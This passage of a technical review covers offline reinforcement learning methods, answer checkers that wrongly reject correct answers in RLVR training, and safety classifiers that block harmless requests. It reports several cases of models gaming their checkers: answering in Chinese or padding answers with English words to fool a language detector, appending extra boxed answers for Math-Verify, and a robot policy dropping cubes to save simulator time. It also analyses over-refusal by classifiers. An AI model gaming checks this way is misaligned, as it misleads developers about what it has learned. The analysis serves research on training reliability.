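where V_ref(s) is the value of a reference policy, normally whatever policy produced the recordings. Once an estimate drops below V_ref, lowering it further no longer reduces the loss, so the push stops. For tasks with a clear end, V_ref can simply be the return that the recordings show from that point on. If the recorded lifts earned 0.5 on average, the good grip's estimate stays at about 0.5 or higher, and a clumsy grip that turns out to be worth 0.3 doesn't overtake it. ("Calibrated" has a narrow meaning here: the policy's estimated value is at least the reference value, which need not make it accurate.)

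The 11 tasks were four mazes for a four-legged robot, three kitchen tasks, three tasks for a simulated hand and one for the camera-based arm. The regret in the last column is the average shortfall during practice, and 1 is the worst possible score.

| Method | Average score before practice | After practice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
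| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Cal-QL finished with the best score on 9 of the 11 tasks. It differed most from CQL on a task where the hand turns a pen. During practice, CQL's score on that task fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. The floor didn't always help before practice. On one kitchen task, Cal-QL scored 38 after offline training and CQL scored 56, though Cal-QL then reached 80 and CQL dropped to 50.

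Cal-QL's floor on values helps most when the recorded data is narrow. Nakamoto and colleagues made a maze dataset with a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal. CQL's values fell very low on this data, and its performance dropped during online fine-tuning and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. On a varied dataset from the same maze, CQL's values were almost never below the floor, so the two methods behaved alike.

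The theory behind Cal-QL divides the loss in each round of practice into two parts:

V* − V^π = (V* − max Q) + (max Q − V^π),

where V* is the best possible value and V^π is the current policy's true value. The first part is large when estimates are too low, and the second when they are too high. A floor limits the first part to at most V* − V_ref, so it is most useful when the recorded behaviour was already good. With poor recordings, the floor might be at 0.2, and a clumsy grip worth 0.3 could still overtake a good one.

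### Whether low values are the whole explanation

de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, propose a different cause for the early drop. They suggest that offline training often produces network parameters that are separated from good online solutions by a region of bad ones. To look for such regions, they took a network before practice and the same network afterwards, blended the parameters in varying proportions, and measured how well each blend performed. On a kitchen task and a door-opening task, the blends from all the earlier offline methods did worse than either end. These methods also got worse at the start of practice on both tasks. On a Hopper dataset, three of the four methods had no such valley, and the same three had no drop.

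More data did not prevent the drop in performance. In two environments, de Lara and Shkurti collected increasingly large datasets from a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even when offline training had enough data to learn an optimal policy, online training quickly undid what the agent had learned.

The SMAC method trains the critic so that when the action changes, its value changes in proportion to the change in the action's likelihood in the data. SMAC uses this property because SAC's own best solutions have it. A separate diffusion model estimates the likelihoods and favours actions from successful recordings. Values still rise towards recorded actions, so SMAC is pessimistic too, but it doesn't apply the same penalty to every unfamiliar action.

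On six D4RL tasks, SMAC's performance did not drop at the start of online training with either SAC or TD3. With SAC, its regret was 34% to 58% lower than that of the best competing method on four tasks, and it ranked second and third on the other two. Cal-QL's performance dropped on three of the four tasks where de Lara and Shkurti used it. That doesn't contradict Nakamoto and colleagues' results, because Cal-QL normally keeps its penalty during online training, whereas de Lara and Shkurti switched to plain SAC.

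The valleys are weaker evidence about what causes the drop. Training does not follow a straight line between two sets of parameters, as de Lara and Shkurti acknowledge, so a valley on that line could accompany a drop without causing it. Values that are far too low might also be one reason the valleys exist. Both explanations predict that a better-shaped critic will help.

In *RankQ*, Choi and Xu (2026) object to another feature of CQL and Cal-QL, which is that both favour recorded actions over all others. If most recordings are failures, this can steer the policy towards actions that failed. RankQ therefore trains the critic to rank actions. A successful recorded action should score above a slightly altered copy, which should score above a heavily altered copy, which should score above a random action. A successful action should also beat one taken from an unrelated situation, and a failed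 action only has to beat a random one. For each pair, the critic's loss includes

log(1 + exp(Q(worse) − Q(better))),

which becomes small once the order is right, so there is little pressure to push the worse action down further.

Choi and Xu tested RankQ by using it to fine-tune a large pretrained robot policy in simulation, with 200 of the policy's own recorded attempts and 800 rounds of practice. On cube stacking and on putting a spoon in a bowl, about 80% of the recorded attempts were failures. RankQ's final success rates on these tasks were 64 and 41 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. On an easier task, putting a carrot on a plate, the difference was 9.5 points.

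With 800 recorded attempts and much more practice, Cal-QL learned to stack cubes too, but finished 13.7 points behind RankQ in simulation. The gap was much smaller on a real robot, where the original policy succeeded in 31 of 72 trials, Cal-QL in 61 and RankQ in 64. That RankQ policy was saved 40% of the way through practice. The fully trained version succeeded in 61 trials. It had learned to drop the cube from a height, which saved time in the simulator but made real cubes bounce.

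RankQ can also undervalue good actions. It assumes that actions close to a successful one are better than distant ones, and that none is better than the original. If a recorded attempt succeeded slowly, the critic could therefore learn to score a faster movement too low. Choi and Xu rely on ordinary critic training to correct such mistakes. In their tests, RankQ's policies were slightly slower than its rivals' on the medium-sized mazes, but in simulated cube stacking with 800 recorded attempts they took just over 8 seconds, compared with 10.5 for Cal-QL.

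### Pessimism about rewards only

Zhu and colleagues keep a penalty but apply it only to estimated rewards, not to the critic. Their motivating case is deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, where an implant records brain signals every second but a score for slowness of movement is available only every two minutes, so most of the data has no reward. Their method estimates the missing rewards, lowers each estimate by a multiple of its standard error, and then runs ordinary Q-learning.

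This approach requires broader data coverage than full pessimism does. The data with rewards must cover what the best policy would do, and the combined data must cover what any policy might do. The advantage is that the penalty does not depend on a chain of earlier penalised estimates.

They tested the method on a simulation built from one patient's recordings, with 160 observations that had rewards and 19,200 that did not. Rewards are negative, so totals closer to zero are better.

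| Treatment of missing rewards | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Fill in the lowest reward seen | −1205 |
| Estimate them, no pessimism | −1166 |
| Pessimistic rewards and a pessimistic critic | −1142 |
| Pessimistic rewards only | −1124 |

The method in the first row is an extreme case of reward underestimation, and it did worse than discarding the data without rewards (−1198). In another simulation, its losses increased as Zhu and colleagues added more data without rewards, because it gave every added observation a reward that was too low.

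The second pessimistic layer was unnecessary here because the simulated treatments were random and covered both stimulation levels well. Zhu and colleagues found that a fully pessimistic version of their method did better than the original when the data without rewards came from a nearly optimal policy. Such data contains few examples of other behaviour, so an ordinary critic is more likely to overestimate how good that behaviour is.

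### Offline learning without explicit conservatism

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether offline learning needs a penalty at all. A conservative method in effect prepares for the worst model m of the world that fits the data, and a Bayesian method prepares for the average one:

conservative: max over π of min over m of J(π, m)

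Bayesian: max over π of E_m[J(π, m)],

where J(π, m) is the return of policy π if m is true.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and all the recordings come from it, so the agent knows nothing about the second. A large enough penalty on uncertainty makes the agent play the first machine forever. The Bayesian agent tries the second machine briefly and keeps whichever does better. If the second machine's payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, always playing the better machine pays 0.625 per round on average, compared with 0.5 from the first machine. The agent has to give up a little of that gain to find out which machine is better. It also has to experiment after deployment, which a designer may not want to allow in a hospital.

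The algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment on the recorded data. Each simulated episode starts from a recorded situation and uses one randomly chosen model. It continues until the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. The policy has a memory, so it can infer during an episode which model fits best.

Without a penalty, something else has to prevent overestimation, and in NEUBAY the length of the imagined episodes does this. After H imagined steps, the critic's target is

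r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ,

so the critic's own estimate counts for less as H grows. With γ at 0.99, an estimate that is 10 too high adds 9.9 to the target after one step but only about 0.8 after 256 steps. Shorter episodes were disastrous. When Ni and colleagues made the stopping rule stricter, so that episodes ended once disagreement passed the 90th percentile of the data, the average score on 12 D4RL walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the critic's estimates became far too high.

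On average, the best conservative methods still scored higher. The competing methods in the last two rows are the best of those that also learn a model of the environment.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative rival |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Simulated hand | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Mazes | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set a new best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, although only 3 of those gains were statistically significant. Ni and colleagues grouped the datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by how much of the task it covered. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. Conservative methods therefore still do better on narrow recordings of fairly competent behaviour,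 because copying such behaviour gives a decent score and the models have little information about anything else.

Ni and colleagues also tested NEUBAY with an uncertainty penalty. On a Hopper dataset recorded from a mediocre policy, a well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Averaged over the 12 D4RL datasets, a small penalty made almost no difference, and the largest reduced the score to 57.4. On the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero, every penalty hurt performance, and even the smallest cut the average score from 43.2 to 5.0. The success of rival conservative methods in mazes must therefore come from something other than a penalty on uncertainty.

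Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which they note is common practice for the rival methods too. This makes the comparisons less useful to designers who have only recordings, because they would have to choose the settings, including the strength of any penalty, some other way.

The best amount of pessimism also depends on what the agent will do after offline training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a set of policies trained on the same recordings, ranging from an optimistic one that maximises predicted return to a pessimistic one that minimises uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy earned the highest return when practice continued on the recorded task, but the most optimistic one did when the task's physics and rewards changed.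 The paper's method, HiP3, keeps several of these policies and learns during practice which one to use in each situation. It had the best average performance on both the original and the changed tasks.

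## Answer checkers that reject correct answers

When a language model learns from marked answers, the checker can reject a correct one, such as "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". These low marks are unintentional, unlike the deliberately low estimates of offline methods. Wrong rejections do the most harm on hard questions, where the model gets few answers right and training depends on those few.

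The training method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and developers use it mainly for mathematics and code. Many checkers are rule-based, which means they follow hand-written rules. Others are learned reward models, with a cut-off that turns each score into a pass or a fail.

### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

Most open reasoning models learn with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO has no critic. It judges each answer against other answers to the same question:

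1. The model writes several answers to a question, often eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. Each answer gets an *advantage*, A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation), where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct.

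| Checker's verdicts | Advantage of the two correct answers | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | +1.73 and +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Accepts one | +2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Rejects both | 0 and 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, training pushes the rejected correct answer down exactly as hard as a wrong one. The accepted answer gets a larger push up, but the net upward push on the two correct answers still falls by about a third. In the last row, the model learns nothing from the group.

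False rejections also affect questions that the model already answers correctly. If all eight answers are correct and the checker rejects one, that answer gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. The effects of random rejections cancel out over many groups. If the checker always rejects a particular way of writing the answer, the effects add up, and the model learns to avoid writing it that way.

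### Groups with no accepted answer

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the checker rejects correct answers at a rate β, the chance that a group of eight contains no accepted answer is

(1 − p(1 − β))⁸,

assuming that the checker accepts no wrong answers. With p at 0.1 and a perfect checker, that is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the checker rejects half of the correct answers, it is 0.95⁸, or 66%. The share of groups that teach the model something drops from 57% to 34%.

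Writing 16 answers per question instead of eight would bring the share of empty groups back to 44%, but would take twice the compute. This works only if the rejections are independent. Suppose the checker rejects every correct answer to half of the questions, perhaps because their answer keys are in an unusual format, and none to the rest. The average rejection rate is still one half, but about 72% of groups of eight are empty, and extra answers to the affected questions wouldn't help. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight, though some of it may only reflect the difficulty of the question.

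Wrongful rejections can also be concentrated on problems where correct answers are rare. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that works without an answer key. It rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A designer would learn little about its effect on hard questions from its average error rate.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

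In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based answer checker. They had a language model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, and collected 226,000 correctly formatted answers that the checker had rejected. Two other language models then marked these answers again, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. Xu and colleagues counted these as false rejections. When they read 200 of them themselves, they disagreed with the models on only one.

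The figure is a share of the rejected answers, though the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's answers. The false rejection rate is much lower. If the checker correctly accepted all the other answers, out of roughly a million in total, it rejected 87,000 of about 861,000 correct answers, or 10%. The rate would be somewhat higher if many of the other answers failed the format check.

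The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the response or the answer key. Formatting differences came next, such as missing spaces or different delimiters, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. In one source of problems, a collection of Chinese school mathematics, more than half of the rejections were wrong.

Other audits suggest that rule-based mathematics checkers typically reject about 10% of correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, these checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Acceptance also depends heavily on settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that had the same value as the answer key. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on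 answers it was supposed to handle.

Learned checkers vary even more. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) measured three reward models in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, and Gupta and Joshi report figures for two checkers on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500.

| Checker | Task | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model as verifier | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
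| AceMath-7B-RM | School mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | School mathematics | 32.4% | 21.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Code | 23.3% | 53% |

AceMath-7B-RM is the strictest of the reward models, but its 39.2% rate depends partly on the cut-off. The rate was also measured on solutions in the dataset, half of which El Mansouri and colleagues had made wrong by changing numbers. Answers that a model writes during training could be quite different from these solutions.

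### What false rejections did to training

To see the effect on learning, Xu and colleagues trained two versions of the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 difficult problems. Prime Verifier supplied the rewards, and the two larger models re-marked the answers without influencing training. Early on, Prime Verifier rejected every answer to 50% of the questions, while the larger models rejected every answer to only 35%. The gap narrowed later, but false rejections still made up about 20% of all answers on average. By the end, Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected at least one answer to about half of the questions.

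The choice of questions may have contributed to this high rate. A question can have a low pass rate because the model usually fails or because the checker can't parse the answer. A developer who selects questions with low pass rates therefore collects both kinds.

Xu and colleagues then trained TinyV, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to catch false rejections. They trained it on 159,000 answers, half of them correct. When TinyV is used in training another model, the rule-based checker marks every answer first, and TinyV rechecks only the rejected ones. This added 6% to the computation needed for training.

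The table gives final accuracy in per cent. Xu and colleagues chose the 250 problems in HardVerify-Math because the answers are hard to check.

| Model and reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rule-based checker | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule-based checker | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
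| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 |

The average gain was 2.6 points for the first model and 2.8 for the second, and most of it came from HardVerify-Math. On the other three tests, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points. A rule-based checker scored those three tests, so a model that had learned to give correct answers in formats the checker couldn't parse would have got no credit for them. The training problems were also ones on which correct answers had already been rejected, so the gain on an ordinary set of problems would probably be smaller.

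Developers often avoid rejecting correct answers by training only on questions with simple numerical answers. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on easily checked problems with the rule-based checker, it scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, lower than when it trained on problems whose answers the checker often misjudged.

### Why random errors might only slow learning

Let α be the rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers, and β its false rejection rate as before. Suppose the errors are random, so that every correct answer has the same chance of rejection whatever it looks like. A correct answer then earns 1 − β on average and a wrong answer earns α. The difference is

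J = (1 − β) − α,

the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. Statisticians call it Youden's index, or Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that favours wrong answers.

If a share p of the answers is correct, the average reward is α + Jp. Subtracting this average gives a correct answer J(1 − p) and a wrong answer −Jp. With a perfect checker, the values would be 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore shrink the signal to J times its size, but don't change its direction as long as J is positive.

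Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a whole training run. They treat each question as a choice among a few recurring kinds of answer, some correct and some wrong. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and the checker's errors only slow this down. If J is zero, there is no trend, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Their rule of thumb is that training with a checker whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

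They tested this in the code-writing experiment mentioned earlier, training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems while flipping the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training. Each score below is an average of five runs.

| Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | J | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
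| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning every time. The noisy runs were still well behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where those runs would have ended up with more training.

### Whether false rejections are the milder error

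Rad and colleagues cite the smaller loss from false rejections at a J of 0.3 as support for their analysis of late training, but that analysis suggests the opposite. In it, the remaining error after t steps eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the checker never rejects a correct answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting the error to a hundredth would take 10 times as many steps in the first case and 100 times as many in the second.

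Their formula does explain the result if we apply it to early training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

J/√(q(1 − q)),

where q = α + Jp is the share of answers that the checker accepts. At the starting success rate of 12.8%, the checker with false rejections accepts about 4% of answers and the one with false acceptances about 74%. Acceptances that are rare get a larger weight, and the formula makes the push towards correct answers 2.3 times as strong with false rejections. (It assumes very large groups. With groups of eight, the ratio is only about 1.2.) Once the model gets more than half of its answers right, the order reverses and false rejections slow learning more.

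This might explain a result that seems to contradict Rad and colleagues. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two small Qwen2.5 models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell faster with false rejections than with false acceptances. GSM8K is much easier than the Python problems. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, small models reached 66% to 78% on it with clean rewards, and in that range false rejections are the worse error according to the formula.

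Mitsuhashi and colleagues also tested whether extra compute makes up for a noisy checker. When they increased the number of answers per question, the gap in accuracy remained and returns diminished sharply. They conclude that reducing false rejections is more effective than adding compute. This counts against the practical advice people draw from "rate, not fate", but it doesn't directly test the theory, because the theory is about how long training lasts, and more answers per question make each step more accurate without adding steps.

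Some models tolerate a great deal of random error in their rewards. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studied noisy rewards in training for reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

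### Errors that follow a pattern

J can mislead because real checkers don't reject correct answers at random. Of two reward models that El Mansouri and colleagues tested, AceMath-7B-RM has a J of 0.59 and Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data has a J of 0.46, so training with AceMath should give better results. Yet Llama-3.2-1B reached only 52.5% on GSM8K with AceMath, compared with 64.0% with the other reward model. Qwen3-0.6B also did worse with AceMath. The error rates were measured on dataset solutions, so one possible explanation is that AceMath rejected more of the answers that these models actually wrote.

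Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied patterned errors using addition and subtraction of decimal numbers, so they could compare each verdict with the true answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. With a perfect checker, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%.

In one test, the checker rejected any correct answer that contained the code for starting a displayed formula, a common habit of these models. Learning was slower at first, while the models dropped the habit, and they then reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect checker. Random rejections had a similar effect. (The exception was OLMo, which Gupta and Joshi note ended lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers.)

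A more extreme checker rejected every answer in English, which at the start included nearly all correct answers. If 1% of a model's answers were in another language and a fifth of those were correct, the checker would accept 0.2% of its answers. With 64 questions per step and four answers to each, that is about one accepted answer every two steps. Learning was slow to begin, but both models eventually got round the rule. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo inserted repeated English words, which caused the language-detection software to misclassify its answers.

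Measured only by arithmetic accuracy, these runs were delayed. But a developer who wanted English answers would probably not consider the model that answered in Chinese a success. The checker had in effect rewarded the model for avoiding English, and nothing in training would bring English back. Milder versions of this happen with real checkers. Gupta and Joshi mention models that learned to append an extra boxed answer to satisfy a checker called Math-Verify.

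The models recovered because some correct answers still passed. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in a domain, such as geometry proofs, the model can't improve in that domain. Youden's J gives the same result when calculated for each domain, since a checker that accepts nothing in geometry has a J of zero there, even if its average over all subjects is 0.9.

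Egashira and colleagues found that false acceptances that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because some of them made performance collapse. They conclude that a checker's error rate before training does not reliably predict the outcome.

### How a delay becomes a lasting loss

The claim that errors affect only the rate of learning assumes that training can continue for as long as necessary. In practice, developers set the number of training steps in advance. If a run with false rejections needs twice as many steps to match a clean run but stops after the same number, it ends with a worse model.

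Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from the model it started as. As in the earlier example of halved rewards, smaller differences in reward then mean a lower share of good answers, and longer training can't overcome this. Random errors shrink the average difference between correct and wrong answers from 1 to J. With a penalty of strength λ (β in the earlier formula), the best policy therefore has

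final odds of a correct answer = starting odds × exp(J/λ).

This applies to Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time.

| Strength of the penalty, λ | Best accuracy with a perfect checker | Best accuracy with J = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 40% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 97% |

With a strong penalty, the errors permanently lowered accuracy by 25 points, but with a weak one they lowered it very little in the end. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors also lower final accuracy under ordinary GRPO with a penalty, and Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they add a penalty to their own model. The "rate, not fate" claim therefore holds only when there is no penalty.

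In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, random errors lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The penalty may explain only part of this drop. Gupta and Joshi note that training also ran for a fixed length and did not use clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

### Adding a second checker

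Punctuation and formatting cause many false rejections, so the easiest fix is often to change the checker's settings. A developer can also send rejected answers to a second checker, as Xu and colleagues did with TinyV.

A second checker of this kind can only turn rejections into acceptances. It recovers correct answers, but it also gives every wrong answer another chance to pass. If it rejects correct answers at a rate β₂ and accepts wrong ones at a rate α₂, and its errors are independent of the first checker's, then J changes by

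β(1 − β₂) − (1 − α)α₂.

If a rule-based checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, adding a second checker with a β₂ of 10% improves J only if the second checker accepts fewer than 9% of wrong answers. The language model in the table of error rates accepted 33.6%, so using it behind the rule-based checker on MATH-500 would lower J from 0.90 to about 0.65. Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's false acceptance rate, so its accuracy gains are the only evidence that it is strict enough. Adding a second checker is riskier if the model being trained learns to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts.

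### Correcting for known error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues leave the checker alone and adjust its rewards. They first estimate α and β from a labelled sample, about 1,500 examples in the case of GSM8K, and then replace each reward r with

r̂ = (r − α)/(1 − α − β).

With AceMath's error rates, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.67 and a rejected one gets −0.03. A correct answer passes 60.8% of the time, so its reward averages 1, while a wrong answer's reward averages 0. These averages are right, although the rewards for individual answers are still wrong.

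This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO or replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors. In Dr. GRPO, the correction divides every advantage by J. This increases the reward's weight relative to the penalty, and J drops out of the formula for the final odds.

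With AceMath as the checker, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2% and Qwen3-0.6B's from 70.9% to 73.2%. On code, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points. In a test with light artificial noise, Llama scored 71.0% with the correction, compared with 65.7% with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction helps the model generalise. A simpler explanation may be that the penalty was too strong for this model. If so, weakening it would also have improved the score with perfect rewards.

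Gupta and Joshi describe another correction, by Cai and colleagues, that needs only the false rejection rate. It estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small verifier. When the checker rejected answers in certain formats, the score was 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it.

| Repair | Gain in accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TinyV on rejected answers | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more training time |
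| Rule-based checker followed by a model-based one | 2.3 points | 25.7% more training time |
| xVerify, a learned checker, in place of Math-Verify | 0.8 points | A language model has to check every answer |
| El Mansouri and colleagues' correction | 0.1 to 6.7 points | A labelled sample |
| Cai and colleagues' corrections, with real checkers | 1.2 to 2.8 points | Estimates of the error rates |

These figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the repairs. If a checker rejects all eight answers in a group, the correction gives all eight the same reward, so their advantages are still zero. A second checker can find the correct answer among them, so it is the better choice for hard questions, where groups with no accepted answers are common, provided that it rarely accepts wrong answers.

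Gradient correction suits checkers that make nearly random errors at rates the developer can measure. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of error rates for all questions, so their correction is the same for geometry as for other subjects, even if the checker rejects every geometry answer and few others. Gupta and Joshi also report a test in which the answer key contained mistakes that the model tended to make. Cai and colleagues' correction failed in that test even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the answer key helped.

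## Safety classifiers that block harmless requests

Safety classifiers, like answer checkers, can reject things they should accept. One might flag "How do I kill a Python process?" as a request for help with violence, although the user only wants to stop a program. If the classifier only filters requests or answers, the error blocks one of them without changing the model, but if the classifier supplies rewards or labels during training, its errors can teach the model itself to refuse harmless requests.

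### Gates and training signals

A gate compares a score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a classifier gives a harm score of 0.1 to every helpful answer to the Python question and 0 to a refusal. If the gate blocks only answers that score above 0.5, all of these answers get through, and the slightly inflated scores make no difference.

The same scores do damage if they are the only reward in training. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the harm score, and a model trained with GRPO writes seven helpful answers and one refusal. The refusal gets a reward of 1 and the helpful answers get 0.9 each. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65 and each helpful answer gets −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the refusal were the only correct answer in the group.

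A uniform error does the reverse: it leaves the advantages unchanged, but it can push every helpful answer over the gate's threshold.

Developers can correct a separate safety classifier more easily than a model's habit of refusing, because they can change the classifier's threshold without retraining the model. Such changes can also make earlier measurements out of date. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous test of the classifier on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, warns that the rates it reports are a snapshot, because the classifier runs on a server and can change independently of the model.

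A product's safety classifiers can block harmless requests even when the model itself rarely refuses them. In its system card for Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model itself very rarely refuses harmless requests on topics that its usage policy covers. Fable 5's users still complained about harmless requests that its safety classifiers had blocked.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

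Few requests are harmful, so most of what even an accurate classifier blocks is harmless. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful and the classifier catches 95% of them. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| False rejection rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
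| 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 84% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 51% |

The 98% and the 0.5% describe the same gate. Whether the gate is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which neither figure measures.

The measured rate of false blocks also depends on whether it is counted per request or per session. If a classifier blocks 0.5% of harmless requests at random, a session of ten harmless requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one block, nearly ten times the rate per request.

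### Errors concentrate in specialist work

Mistaken blocks affect some users more than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Anthropic trained to block information about chemical weapons. The training data came from a "constitution", a written list of forbidden topics and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry.

| Harmless material | Share wrongly blocked |
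|---|---|
| Random sample of conversations with Claude | 0.38% |
| Users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| General chemistry exam questions (MMLU) | 1.5% |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26% |

The first two figures are refusals added to those the model made by itself. The model alone refused 3.6% of the chemistry conversations, so users who asked about chemistry were refused about 7% of the time in total. The 0.38% figure is about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations.

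How Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds may have contributed to the pattern. They limited extra false rejections to 0.5% on ordinary multi-turn conversations, and to 5% on single questions and on a benchmark of alarming but harmless prompts. They set no separate limit for specialist questions, so the gate could reject a quarter of them and still meet every target.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the false rejections to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. At the same detection rate, larger classifiers generally rejected fewer chemistry questions. In preliminary experiments, they also reduced false rejections by finding harmless topics that one version of the classifier over-blocked, adding them to the constitution's list of permitted topics, and retraining.

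They also found that the classifier worked better when built from a model without safety training. Their explanation is that safety training can leave a model with overly broad biases, such as treating every discussion of explosives as harmful. A classifier built from a model that over-refuses may therefore block harmless requests too.

### Giving flagged requests a second look

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the average rate. Its system has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. It checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second, more accurate stage, which decides whether to block them. The first stage can be much too strict without users noticing, as long as the second corrects its mistakes. In an earlier version with a different first stage,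 about 10% of traffic went on to the second.

Like TinyV's rechecks of mathematics answers, the second stage can remove false rejections but can't catch anything the first stage wrongly passed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage of the earlier version to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

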